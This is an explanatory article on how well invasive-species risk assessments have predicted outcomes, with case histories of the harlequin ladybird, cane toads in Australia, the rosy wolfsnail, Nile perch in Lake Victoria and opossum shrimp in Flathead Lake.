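# The predictive record of invasive-species risk assessment

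## What is being predicted when a species is introduced

Invasive-species risk assessment is the practice of judging, before a species reaches a new region, whether it is likely to spread or do harm there. Governments use it to decide which plants and animals people may import, and which insects they may release to control pests. It is part of invasion biology, the branch of ecology that studies introduced species, those that people have moved outside their native range on purpose or by accident. How much an assessor can know before a species is released depends on which event the assessor is trying to predict, because an invasion consists of several.

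### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) merged two older schemes, one from botany and one from zoology, into four successive stages. Transport carries individuals beyond their native range. Introduction puts them into the wild, either through escape from captivity or cultivation or through direct release, as when a ship empties its ballast water. Establishment means that a population sustains itself over several generations, which requires individuals to survive and reproduce fast enough. Spread means that their descendants start new populations away from the point of release. Each stage has barriers, and most species fail at one of them.

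Blackburn and colleagues left harm, which ecologists call impact, out of the sequence because it can occur before the other stages are complete. A single fox that got onto Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact without founding a population. Other ecologists add impact as a fifth stage, and a risk assessor has to consider it either way. The stages are also harder to separate in the field than in theory. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* points out that establishment and spread are especially hard to tell apart, because a population often stays at low numbers before it grows.

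*Ten years of invasion* (Roy and Brown, 2015) traces the harlequin ladybird, *Harmonia axyridis*, an Asian beetle that eats aphids, through every stage of its invasion of Britain. Transport began when growers in continental Europe released the beetle to control pests, mostly in glasshouses, and some beetles could escape. Nobody released it in Britain on purpose. It flew in from the continent or came with cargo, and an observer in Essex first reported it in 2004. The beetles survived their first winter, bred in 2005, and have since usually completed two generations a year. Between 2004 and 2008 they spread north at about 105 kilometres a year, with some human help. One reached Scotland in a suitcase, and others that arrived at a supermarket in Derby started a population there.

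Seven of the eight native ladybird species that researchers assessed declined in distribution, and the declines correlate with the harlequin ladybird's arrival. The mechanism is less certain. Harlequins readily eat other ladybirds in laboratory dishes, and researchers have found DNA from two native species in the guts of harlequin larvae. But an American field study found no evidence that harlequins ate ladybird eggs, and suggested competition for food as one explanation.

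### A separate forecast for each stage

An assessor could have asked four questions about this beetle: whether it would reach Britain, whether it would form a lasting population, how far it would spread, and what it would damage. Each requires different evidence. Arrival depends mostly on trade routes, establishment depends mostly on climate and natural enemies, and harm depends heavily on what already lives there.

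A species' record at one stage also does not settle what happens at the next. People released the harlequin ladybird in North America from 1916, in Europe from 1982 and in South America from 1986, but for decades it did not establish (Lombaert, Guillemaud and colleagues, 2010, *Bridgehead Effect in the Worldwide Invasion of the Biocontrol Harlequin Ladybird*). Releases in the Caucasus began in 1927 and included more than 107,000 beetles in Georgia in the 1980s alone, yet *History of the Biodiversity of Ladybirds (Coccinellidae) at the Black Sea Coast* dates the region's first established population to 2011. In 1985, after almost seventy years of failures, an assessor would have had good grounds to predict another, but a wild population appeared in Louisiana in 1988. Others followed in Oregon in 1991, Belgium and Argentina in 2001 and South Africa in 2004.

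The same species can also stop at different stages in different places. Budgerigars that escape in Britain soon die. A flock on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, bred from 1972 to 1975, apparently only because people fed and sheltered it. In Florida the birds multiplied and spread widely, then declined for unknown reasons.

Ricciardi and Cohen directly tested whether introduced species that spread faster do more harm, in *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007). They collected rates of spread for 67 introduced animals, plants and seaweeds, and scored each species' worst effect on native species from 0, for no demonstrable harm, to 7, for declines of more than 80 per cent in at least two native species in several regions. Average rate of spread had effectively no correlation with harm (−0.04). For mammals, fishes, amphibians and reptiles, they also compared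 harm with the share of introductions that had succeeded, and found a correlation of 0.10, too weak to distinguish from chance. They note that goldfish have spread around the world without substantial ecological impact, while an Asian clam that has hardly spread has had strong effects in San Francisco Bay.

Their ranking records how severe the impact was at the worst sites. It does not measure total damage, which tends to grow with the area invaded, and it leaves out losses to farming and changes to soil or water. *Are High-Impact Species Predictable?*, a study of introduced grasses in northern Australia, found that rate of spread was one of only two general predictors of serious impact. This predictor is of little use at the border because nobody can measure how fast a plant spreads until it has established widely.

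### Two meanings of "invasive"

The word "invasive" can refer to a species' spread or to the harm it does. Ecologists mostly use it for an established species, one with a self-sustaining wild population, that spreads fast or far. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* (Soto, Balzani and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping to that sense and recording impact separately. In laws and policy papers, it mostly refers to harm. A 1999 US executive order covers any non-native species whose introduction is likely to cause economic or environmental harm, so a species can count as invasive based on a forecast alone.

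The definition of "invasive" changes how many species count. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a report for the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES, reserve the word for established species that have spread and done harm. They count more than 37,000 established introduced species worldwide and more than 3,500 with evidence of harm, a little under a tenth. The share ranges from 6 per cent of introduced plants to 22 per cent of introduced invertebrates. Ricciardi and Cohen cite an estimate that as few as half of the plants called invasive because they spread do ecological harm. The strictest standard counts only plants that transform ecosystems over substantial areas, which Richardson and colleagues (2000), in *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants*, put at about 10 per cent of invasive plants.

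Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), whose database holds 37,591 established species, note in *Biological invasions* that neither spread nor negative impact has an agreed quantitative definition. Agreeing on definitions would not settle every case. A species that nobody has studied is recorded as having no documented harm, and people can disagree about whether a species is a nuisance or a resource. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, in *The impacts of biological invasions*, give the example of two introduced spinefoot fishes that have stripped Mediterranean reefs of their algal forests but rank first in Cyprus's fisheries by volume and value.

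Whether a prediction counts as correct depends on which meaning of "invasive" the scorer uses. If an assessor had flagged the goldfish, that would be a success under the first meaning and, according to Ricciardi and Cohen's assessment, a false alarm under the second.

### Propagule pressure

Establishment depends partly on how many individuals people release and how often. Ecologists call this propagule pressure, and it is not a trait of the species. In the simplest model, each individual has the same independent chance *p* of founding a population. The chance that all *N* individuals fail is then (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a release of ten individuals has about a 1 per cent chance of success, and a release of a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance. One failed release is therefore weak evidence that a species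 cannot live in a place. Blackburn and colleagues cite the starling, which succeeded in New York after an earlier introduction there had failed.

A forecast of whether a species will establish is partly a forecast of human behaviour. An assessor can measure a garden plant's seeds and compare its home climate with that of the new region, but cannot know how many nurseries will stock it.

But a large release can fail for the same reason as a small one. Individuals released together share a climate, a season and often a breeding stock, so their chances of success are not independent. If each beetle released in Georgia had had even a one in ten thousand chance of founding a population, independent of the others, at least one population would almost certainly have taken hold.

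### Newcomers and residents that change

An ecosystem is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts change in response to one another, so the behaviour of the whole shifts over time. A species may change somewhat between being assessed and invading, and the community that receives it will also change.

The harlequin ladybird probably evolved after it was introduced. Lombaert and colleagues compared 18 genetic markers in beetles from Asia, from a European breeding stock and from five invaded areas, then simulated up to a million data sets for each possible route of invasion to see which route fitted best. The populations in South America and Africa came from eastern North America, as did the European population, which also had a large admixture from the breeding stock. A single successful population had supplied colonists to three other continents, after decades in which releases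 from Asia had failed. Lombaert and colleagues infer that the beetle underwent an evolutionary shift in eastern North America. They did not identify the shift, so their evidence for it is the pattern of failures and successes. If they are right, examining Asian beetles in 1916 could not have revealed it.

Resident species can also change. In a British field study, parasites attacked under 2 per cent of harlequin ladybird pupae, compared with 21 per cent of native seven-spot ladybird pupae. Roy and Brown thought it plausible that native enemies would begin to adapt to the harlequin over the following decade. If they did, an early estimate of the harlequin's advantage would be too high.

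An assessment can also underestimate the harm a species will do. In *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) sort established populations by whether their spread and their impact are low or visible, and stress that a population can move from one state to another. The seaweed *Rugulopteryx okamurae* was introduced to a French lagoon in 2002 and for 13 years had no visible impact and did not spread further. In 2015 it reached the Strait of Gibraltar, where it overgrew reefs and did massive ecological and economic damage.

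A climate model still predicted the harlequin's expansion across Europe well. But it marked nearly all of mainland Britain as suitable except northern Scotland, and the beetle is scarce across much of the rest of Scotland too.

### The four outcomes of a screening decision

A border official needs a yes-or-no answer rather than a list of interacting factors. A screening test either flags a species as a likely invader or clears it, and the species either would or would not become invasive if introduced, so there are four possible outcomes.

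| | The species would become invasive | The species would stay harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The test flags it** | Correct flag | False alarm |
| **The test clears it** | Miss | Correct clearance |

Sensitivity is the share of true invaders that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless species that it clears. Both are calculated from species already known to be invasive or harmless, but the official does not know which kind a new species is. To judge how far to trust a flag, the official needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged species that really are invaders.

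Predictive value depends on both the test and the base rate, the share of all candidate species that would become invasive. When invaders are rare, a test that wrongly flags only a small fraction of harmless species can still produce more false alarms than correct flags, because harmless species are so much more numerous. The tens rule, a rule of thumb that about one species in ten passes each step from import to pest, implies that invaders are very rare. The base rate also depends on how "invasive" is defined, so changing the definition alone can raise or lower a test's predictive value.

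Misses are easier to discover than false alarms. People can find a harmful species once it has been let in and spreads, but when a harmless species is kept out, nobody learns that it would have been harmless. Even a clearance that looks correct may later prove wrong. Anyone who had cleared the harlequin ladybird as harmless in 1916 would have seemed right until 1988.

### Tests on past cases and forecasts made in advance

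Because outcomes can take decades to appear, researchers usually test a screening system on species that arrived long ago. They score each species as if it were new and compare the scores with what happened. This takes only months, but it can make the system look more accurate than it is. The scorers may know how each species turned out. The researchers also choose the proportion of invaders in the sample, which may be far from the base rate among real import applications.

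Invasion history, meaning whether a species has already become invasive somewhere else, is legitimate evidence if it exists at the time of the decision. In a test on old cases, however, it can include invasions that happened after the decision. Many newcomers also have no invasion history. According to *Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS)*, about a quarter of first records in a country or territory are of species not previously recorded as introduced anywhere in the world.

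A forecast, in the strict sense, is written down before the outcome is known. The entomologist Michael Majerus and colleagues published several about the harlequin ladybird soon after it was first recorded in Britain, drawing on its history in America. The beetle had already arrived, so the predictions dealt mainly with spread and harm. The group expected the beetle to cover the entire British mainland by 2008. It was in every region of England and Wales by 2009. Scotland had its first record in 2007, but still had few records and little breeding when Roy and Brown reviewed the predictions in 2015. The prediction of harm to other aphid-eating insects held up well. The beetle did become a nuisance in houses, though a minor one. It was still unclear whether it would help farmers by eating aphids, because too few people had studied the question.

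Roy and Brown marked each factor as important, unimportant or undecided in the beetle's success, rather than marking these predictions right or wrong. They gave the forecast for the whole mainland a plus for the beetle's ability to disperse, even though Scotland was an exception.

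## Cane toads in Australia, from 1935 to today

The cane toad, *Rhinella marina*, is a large, poisonous toad from Central and South America. Sugar scientists released it in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. It now occupies more than 1.2 million square kilometres of Australia, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. As with the harlequin ladybird, forecasters published predictions early enough for later researchers to check them, but this time the forecasters disagreed.

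### What the promoters expected

Queensland farmers began growing cane commercially in the 1860s, and by the 1880s they had serious losses from white grubs, the root-eating larvae of up to 13 species of native beetle. In 1900 the state government set up the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations to help them. Its entomologists tried insecticides, soil fumigants, parasitic fungi and native insects. Some of these methods showed promise, but PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* notes that the promising ones were too expensive or hard to obtain.

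The idea of using toads came from Puerto Rico. In 1932, Raquel Dexter presented a paper on the toads' diet in the island's cane fields to a congress of sugar technologists there. Dissections showed that the toads ate beetles, and grub numbers had fallen at about the time the toads were released. Neither fact showed that the toads had caused the fall. But Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist who chaired the session, was impressed enough to take two cases of toads home to Hawaii, as Luke Keogh recounts in *Introducing the cane toad*, in the Queensland Historical Atlas. Arthur Bell of the Queensland bureau also attended the congress and sent home a favourable report. By 1934, *Nature* had printed an item headed "Toads save sugar crop".

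An Argentinian moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, had brought the introduced prickly-pear cactus under control in Australia after its release there in 1926. The historian Peter Griggs has speculated that this success influenced the bureau's decision to try the toad.

*TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012), a history built from newspaper reports, includes an article on what the toad's supporters told the annual conference of Queensland cane growers. They believed the toad would thrive in North Queensland, since it lived from Mexico to Argentina and from sea level to 6,000 feet. They expected it to be very effective against the greyback beetle, the region's worst cane pest, and probably useful against weevils, army worms and mole crickets. They saw little risk to helpful insects, which are mostly active by day, and no evidence that the toad would do any harm.

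In June 1935, Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at the bureau, and two local colleagues caught 102 toads on suburban lawns in Honolulu in one night. All but one survived the voyage to Australia. They laid eggs a week after reaching their pen at Meringa, near Gordonvale. On 19 August, eleven weeks after the toads were caught, Mungomery and his junior colleague James Buzacott released 2,400 toads in the district. Griggs found no evidence that the bureau had first tested whether the toads would eat Queensland's cane beetles, and nobody had assessed the possible harm to other animals.

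Mungomery had warned a year earlier that the path to success in biological control was "strewn with the remains of optimistic attempts", and that a false step might upset the whole biological balance. *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014), a history of the invasion, opens with the passage.

He also had wide support. In *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*, published in The Conversation, Nigel Turvey lists the national science council, the sugar industry, the Queensland premier and the prime minister among those who endorsed the toad. Turvey argues that this consensus discouraged scientists from asking whether the animal was suitable.

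### Froggatt's warning and the ban

Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, was the only opponent to make his views public. He heard about the release from Pemberton, who passed through Sydney after a conference in Brisbane in September 1935. In a paper in the 1936 volume of *The Australian Naturalist*, Froggatt expressed concern that the toad had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year round. He concluded that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". Other scientists called his views "decidedly pessimistic" and accused him of "an incurable bias".

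In late 1935, Froggatt persuaded the federal Department of Health to ban further releases. Cane growers protested that they had spent much time and money investigating the toads, and that the federal authorities had raised no objection to importing them. Queensland's agriculture minister, Frank Bulcock, and its premier, William Forgan Smith, appealed on the growers' behalf to Prime Minister Joseph Lyons, who lifted the ban in September 1936. The bureau then released toads throughout the sugar districts.

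The ban on new releases probably came too late to prevent an invasion, because thousands of young toads were already in the wild around Gordonvale and Innisfail. PestSmart reports that the population had grown at least 24-fold in under two months.

### Why the toads did not control the beetles

Cane toads hunt on the ground, where they can catch adult beetles but not the grubs that feed on roots. This was less of a problem in Puerto Rico, where the adult beetles reportedly fed in trees each night and returned to the soil in the morning. But greyback beetles stay in the trees for about 14 days after they emerge from the soil, then return to the ground to lay eggs.

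The Rockhampton *Morning Bulletin* explained this difference in 1935, as the toads arrived. It concluded that success would depend on how long the greybacks stayed within the toads' reach, and that people could find this out only once the toads were numerous. But the entomologists could have learned something earlier by putting toads and greybacks together in a pen.

Bell conceded in 1947 that the toad had been of little use against cane beetles, though he credited it with success against another pest, the cane borer. His state's agriculture department nevertheless told worried graziers that toads had greatly improved the beetle situation. When the bureau published a fifty-year history in 1950, Mungomery wrote the chapter on insect research and did not mention the toad.

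Nobody formally evaluated the toads' effect on the crop for 85 years. Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020), in *A famous failure*, found no significant increase in sugar production after the release. They suggest that toads may have helped the beetles by eating ants and fatally poisoning monitor lizards, both of which preyed on the beetles. Rats that damage cane, which can eat toads without ill effect, also became more abundant. These explanations are plausible but less certain than the main result. Total sugar production is also too coarse a measure to rule out a small local benefit. Growers today control the beetles with chemical pesticides, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*.

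The promoters were right that the toad would establish itself in Australia but wrong that it would be useful. They had much better evidence for the first claim, because the toad had already spread to several tropical countries and survived there. The case for its usefulness rested on a coincidence in Puerto Rico and on reports from places such as Hawaii, where toads had lived for only three years.

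Officials underestimated how far cane toads would spread. In 1947 they doubted that toads could have reached Brisbane and said that southern Queensland was too dry for them to breed much. Toads have since crossed into New South Wales, and Cane Toads in Oz, a website run by Richard Shine's research team, describes firmly established populations around Longreach, in the dry west of Queensland.

### How the invasion accelerated

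The toads spread in two main directions from the Queensland coast. The front moving north-west through the tropics advanced by less than 15 kilometres a year at first and later by more than 50, while the front moving south into New South Wales has stayed below 10 (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021, *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*). *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar range for the tropical front, from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year over 80 years.

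Dated sightings show that the toads' spread has sped up. They reached Kakadu National Park, roughly 1,500 kilometres in a straight line from Gordonvale, in 2001, having averaged a little over 20 kilometres a year since 1935. They then covered about 1,100 kilometres more to reach the Broome area by November 2026, averaging about 45 kilometres a year.

The standard mathematical theory of spread predicts that an invasion front eventually advances at a constant speed of 2√(*rD*). Here *r* is the population's growth rate when it is sparse, and *D* is a diffusion coefficient that measures how quickly its members scatter as they wander at random. R. A. Fisher and a group led by Andrey Kolmogorov worked this out independently in 1937. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the theory fitted the spread of muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905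 well, because the square root of the area they occupied, plotted against time, gave a straight line. For the front to accelerate, *r* or *D* must increase, and there is good evidence that *D* increased in the tropical toads.

Shine, Alford and colleagues combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. The toads were fairly sedentary in French Guiana, part of their native range, and in Hawaii and eastern Australia. Across tropical Australia, their average daily movement increased towards the invasion front, from about 20 metres to 200 metres.

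Benjamin Phillips and colleagues had reported in *Nature* in 2006 that toads at the front had longer legs and moved faster. Biologists explain the change by a process called spatial sorting, which works as follows:

1. In each generation, the toads that travel furthest end up together at the edge of the range.
2. They breed with one another, because slower toads have not arrived yet.
3. Their offspring inherit some of their parents' tendency to travel.
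4. The fastest of those offspring move ahead and breed with one another, and the cycle repeats.

This sorting depends only on where each toad ends up, so it can happen even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones. Ordinary natural selection can add to the effect. Toads are scarce at the front and their numbers grow quickly there, which favours those that reproduce faster.

Local conditions alone do not seem to explain why toads at the invasion front travel further. Researchers bred toads from different regions and raised the offspring in the same place, and the offspring of front toads still dispersed faster. *The accelerating anuran* reports that differences in how toads hop also persisted in captivity. The radio-tracking results suggest that toads first stopped returning to the same daytime shelter, and that later generations began to travel further each night.

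Leg length probably contributed to the acceleration, but the evidence for a change in behaviour is stronger. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, measured more than 3,000 wild toads at 67 sites in Hawaii and Australia. Leg length did not increase steadily as the toads moved west. Relative to body length, limbs were shortest in populations 11 to 20 years old and longer both at the front and in older populations. Females had their longest limbs at the front, and males in the long-established populations. Genes accounted for between 2 and 17 per cent of the variation, depending on the bone, and the lowest estimates were statistically compatible with zero.

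The toads in Hawaii did not accelerate. Shine, Alford and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of empty habitat and to porous volcanic soils, which make long journeys risky for an animal that dries out easily. In Australia, cold nights probably slow the southern front, which has moved faster in unusually warm decades. The original stock could already travel fast, since some toads everywhere move long distances when conditions suit them, but constant travel became normal only where there was a large expanse of suitable country.

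### Measured harm to native animals

Cane toads do most of their damage by fatally poisoning frog-eating predators that try to eat them, according to Shine's 2010 review, *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*. Many Australian predators had no evolutionary history with toads of this family and no resistance to their toxins. The animals at risk are mostly large: monitor lizards, bluetongue skinks, several snakes, freshwater crocodiles, and quolls, which are cat-sized carnivorous marsupials.

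The yellow-spotted monitor, a large lizard of the tropical north, has suffered some of the worst declines, of more than 90 per cent. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) compared 45 sites that toads had reached at different times. The species had collapsed where toads were present, and at most sites it showed no sign of recovery, even where toads had lived for up to 80 years. Two smaller relatives, Mertens' and Mitchell's water monitors, declined by nearly half over five years in a study that began before the toads arrived.

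The lace monitor of the east coast has done much better. Its numbers fall when toads first arrive, but it remains common in many places that toads colonised long ago. Pettit and colleagues suggest that it has more alternative food.

The loss of a predator can also help its prey. *Invasive toads shift predator–prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* reports that as the water monitors declined, the share of crimson finch nests that fledged young rose from 55 to 81 per cent. The researchers had predicted such an increase before measuring it.

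Shine's review found that some badly affected species recover within a few decades. Individual predators that survive tasting a toad learn to avoid toads, and populations can adapt over generations. For example, Phillips and Shine reported in 2006 that black snakes had rapidly adapted to toads. The later results for yellow-spotted monitors show that recovery is far from general.

### Feared effects that researchers did not find

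Some early warnings went much further than the evidence now supports. Shine found no native species that toads had driven to extinction, and found that many species widely thought to be at risk were unaffected. Many birds and rodents tolerate the poison. Other predators refuse to eat toads, by instinct or after a bad experience.

Cane toads share their Australian range with 80 species of ground-nesting birds, whose eggs and chicks they might eat. *How many of Australia's ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk* judged the impact on these birds to be minimal but called for detailed field observations. In 2010, Beckmann and Shine described the danger to domestic chickens as a myth.

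Careful experiments could also mislead. In 2011, Brown, Phillips and Shine found that field data did not support laboratory predictions about tropical snakes. Findings on freshwater crocodiles varied by location. Letnic, Webb and Shine reported mass deaths in tropical Australia in 2008, but in 2012 Somaweera and Shine found no such impact at Lake Argyle.

Researchers began looking for harm too late to be sure of its full extent. The first survey of the toad's effects on Australian wildlife appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release, and a local population of a native species could have vanished unrecorded from the Queensland coast before then. People would have been more likely to notice the extinction of a whole species of large lizard or snake.

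Predictions of general ecological collapse have so far failed, but the narrower prediction that toads would devastate large frog-eating predators was correct for several species. In 2014, Shine and Phillips, who had made some of these forecasts themselves, judged that scientists had done "an abysmal job" of predicting the toad's future, including both where it would spread and what it would harm.

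Froggatt's warning was more accurate, though it is hard to grade exactly. The toad did become a major pest. Whether it became as great a pest as the rabbit depends on the measure. It is less widespread, but PestSmart reports that Australians consistently rank it as their most hated invasive animal. Froggatt wrote only that this "may" happen, so a harmless toad would not strictly have proved him wrong. His reasons were also incomplete. The toad does have enemies, including water rats that avoid the poisonous parts, and his famous sentence does not mention the poison, which causes most of the damage.

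One correct warning is also weak evidence of how reliable Froggatt's judgement was in general. People remember him because the toad spread. To know whether sceptics like him were good forecasters, a historian would also have to count the objections to introductions that turned out harmless, and those objections are much easier to forget.

### The front in 2026

By November 2026 the toads were 107 kilometres east of Broome, on the coast of Western Australia, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026). Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) reports on a study led by Curtin University, which predicts that toads will invade the Pilbara, the next large region to the south, by 2041 if nobody stops them. The study also predicts that they could occupy three quarters of the Pilbara and threaten 25 native species.

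Western Australia plans to stop the toads in a strip of dry country between the coast and the Great Sandy Desert. Toads advance in the wet season but need water to survive the dry months, and in this strip they can get it only at watering points built for cattle. Curtin University's *Toad-ally awesome project to halt cane toad invasion of the Pilbara* describes a plan to keep toads out of 150 of these points by replacing open dams with tanks and troughs that cattle can use but toads cannot enter. The state government announced money for the first stage in July 2024, and the project received its final funding and approval in 2026.

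Curtin's researchers expect toads to reach the strip in the 2027–28 wet season, which will provide an early test. If the barrier holds, the forecast that toads would fill three quarters of the Pilbara by 2041 will remain untested.

Conservation workers are trying to prepare predators for the toads' arrival by feeding them very young toads, which carry little poison. The predator feels sick briefly and learns to leave toads alone, including the large ones that would kill it. *Protecting Kimberley wildlife from the cane toad invasion* (2026), from Western Australia's conservation department (DBCA), describes this training for species such as the yellow-spotted monitor.

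### Whether the outcome was a surprise

The failure against the beetles should not have surprised the bureau. Its entomologists had studied cane beetles for about 25 years, and a newspaper reader in 1935 could have learned why greybacks might escape. The promoters also knew that the toads were poisonous. Keogh describes how Mungomery and his companions carefully avoided the poison glands when they picked toads off lawns in Honolulu. But the promoters did not investigate what the poison would do to Australian animals that eat frogs. In 1938 Bulcock ridiculed a report that a toad had poisoned a greyhound, although his own department later acknowledged that toads had poisoned dogs that held them in their mouths for some time.

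A few feeding trials in 1935 would have revealed that cane toads were a danger to some predators. They would not have reliably estimated the scale of that danger, since even 70 years later laboratory results poorly predicted what happened to wild snakes.

The acceleration is a better candidate for a real surprise. Toads in Hawaii and the native range moved little, averaging less than 10 metres a day at some sites. A forecaster who had measured the first advance across Queensland and used the theory of 1937 would have expected the same speed to continue, with toads arriving near Broome many decades later than they did.

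## Other deliberate releases, with and without testing

The Queensland bureau released cane toads without testing them, and over the next four decades officials elsewhere released a predatory snail, a large predatory fish and a small shrimp on similarly thin evidence. They misjudged the effects of all three. Scientists who release insects to control weeds have worked more carefully, especially since the 1960s. Before a release, they offer the insect a range of plants and record which ones it eats and breeds on. Their forecasts are much narrower, and reviewers have compared them with the results of several hundred introductions.

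### The rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands

The giant African land snail established itself in Hawaii in 1936 and was soon eating crops. In 1947, government agencies and sugar planters began looking for animals to control it. According to *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*, they released 17 species of predatory snail, and at least three established wild populations. One was the rosy wolfsnail, *Euglandina rosea*, which biologists now regard as several closely related species. Agricultural authorities in French Polynesia released wolfsnails on Tahiti in 1974 and on Moorea in 1977, also to control the African snail.

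The people who released the wolfsnail expected it to reduce a pest snail, but did not consider that it would eat other snails too. A wolfsnail follows the slime trails of most kinds of snail, on the ground and several metres up trees. The trees of the Society Islands, which include Tahiti and Moorea, held dense populations of native snails of the family Partulidae. These snails had no known natural predators and bred slowly, bearing 4 to 41 live young a year, depending on the species. A wolfsnail eats about 45 to 52 snails of their size in a year, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*.

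Nobody monitored the releases. The first survey on Moorea, in 1980, found wolfsnails beyond where they had been released. By 1982 they had spread widely, and very few tree snails remained in the areas they had reached. The Society Islands had 55 native species of tree snail by Gerlach's count, or 61 according to *Moorean tree snail survival revisited*. Gerlach reports that at least 75 per cent of these species disappeared from the wild within a decade. The African snail remained a pest.

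The evidence that wolfsnails caused the extinctions is unusually good, because the tree snails had already withstood heavy collecting. Henry Crampton, an American biologist, took about 400,000 of them in the early twentieth century. When two other biologists resurveyed Moorea in 1962, they could explain any notable change by differences in where they and Crampton had collected. A few small populations have survived the wolfsnails, mostly where predators are scarce, and the wolfsnails have declined as their prey ran out.

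### Nile perch in Lake Victoria

In 1954, somebody secretly put Nile perch into the Ugandan side of Lake Victoria, where catches of native tilapia and other food fish had fallen. The Nile perch is a large predator that people like to eat, and supporters of the introduction hoped it would make up for the lost catch. Officials in Uganda and Kenya added a few hundred more in 1962 and 1963, most of them fingerlings.

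Biologists had warned against this. Michael Graham, who led the lake's first fishery survey in the 1920s, wrote that it would be very dangerous to introduce a large predator without extensive research. Geoffrey Fryer, a biologist who worked on African lakes, argued in print in 1960, before the official releases, that the perch would eat the native fish on which the existing fisheries depended.

For about twenty years the warnings appeared to be wrong, because the perch stayed scarce. Then it replaced most native species in Ugandan catches between 1982 and 1985, and in Tanzanian catches between 1983 and 1987. Researchers proposed various triggers for the sudden boom. *Was Lates Late?* tests a simpler explanation, steady growth from a very small start, and finds that it can account for the timing across the lake as a whole. If 400 fish doubled in number every year, for example, there would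 be about 400 million after twenty years. More than nine tenths of the increase would come in the last four years, so an observer could easily mistake the early growth for failure.

The greatest losses were among the haplochromines, small cichlids that had evolved into hundreds of species found only in this lake. Before the 1980s, an hour's trawl in Tanzania's Mwanza Gulf brought up an average of 1,140 kilograms of them, according to *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*. They then almost vanished from the gulf. By the 1990s, biologists thought more than 200 species were extinct, though *Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* notes that some populations have since recovered.

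The perch's supporters, unlike the cane toad's, were right about its main benefit. *Tropical fish in a warming world* describes how the perch became the basis of Africa's largest inland fishery and a valuable export. Heavy fishing has since reduced the catch and allowed some native species to increase again.

Researchers disagree about how much of the damage the perch caused. *Testing alternative hypotheses for the decline of cichlid fish in Lake Victoria* used fossil teeth in cores of lake mud to extend the record beyond the 30 to 40 years covered by fishing surveys. Both haplochromines and the larger, tilapia-like cichlids began to decline before anyone caught a Nile perch in the gulf. The study suggests that nutrient pollution started the decline of the haplochromines, and that more intensive fishing may have started that of the larger cichlids. *Anthropogenic Eutrophication Drives Major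 Food Web Changes in Mwanza Gulf, Lake Victoria* dates the start of this pollution to about 1920. It attributes the growth of algae to added nutrients rather than changes in the food web, which makes it hard to blame the pollution on the perch.

Despite these findings, the perch may have contributed to the loss of the haplochromines. The haplochromines could have been declining for decades and still have filled trawl nets in the 1970s, and their near disappearance coincided with the perch boom. The study of fossil teeth also leaves open the possibility that the perch sped up the loss of species offshore. Fryer was probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows how many of the lost species would have survived in a polluted, heavily fished lake without the perch.

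### Opossum shrimp in Flathead Lake

Managers in Montana wanted to give more food to the kokanee, a landlocked form of sockeye salmon introduced to Flathead Lake in 1916. The idea came from Kootenay Lake in British Columbia. Biologists had introduced opossum shrimp, crustaceans one to two centimetres long, there in 1949 to feed rainbow trout, and found that kokanee grew much faster and larger. Managers then stocked the shrimp in more than 100 lakes in the north-western United States and Canada. Montana's wildlife department put them into three lakes upstream of Flathead Lake in 1968 and 1975. The shrimp drifted downstream and appeared in Flathead Lake in 1981.

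The managers had not considered when and where the two animals feed. Kokanee hunt by day, mostly in the top 30 metres of water. Opossum shrimp spend the day deeper, on or near the bottom, and rise at night, when kokanee cannot hunt them well. The salmon therefore ate few shrimp, while the shrimp ate the salmon's main food, tiny crustaceans called water fleas. Kootenay Lake had been an exception because rising currents carried the shrimp into a shallow bay, where they had no deep water to hide in by day.

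Spencer, McClelland and Stanford (1991), in *Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement*, traced the effects through the food web. The average density of water fleas fell from 2.8 to 0.35 per litre. The yearly peak count of kokanee salmon in the main spawning stream ranged from 26,000 to 118,000 between 1979 and 1985, then fell to 330 in 1987 and 50 in 1989. Anglers, who had often caught more than 100,000 kokanee a year, reported none in 1988 or 1989. The number of bald eagles that gathered at the stream to eat the salmon fell from 639 in 1981 to 25 in 1989.

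The kokanee were under other pressures. Two dams had dried out some of their spawning grounds, and anglers often took at least half of the adults in a year. Spencer and colleagues also suspected that young lake trout had grown better on a diet of shrimp and then eaten more kokanee. But the dams had stood for more than 35 years without destroying the population, which collapsed within a few years of the shrimp's arrival.

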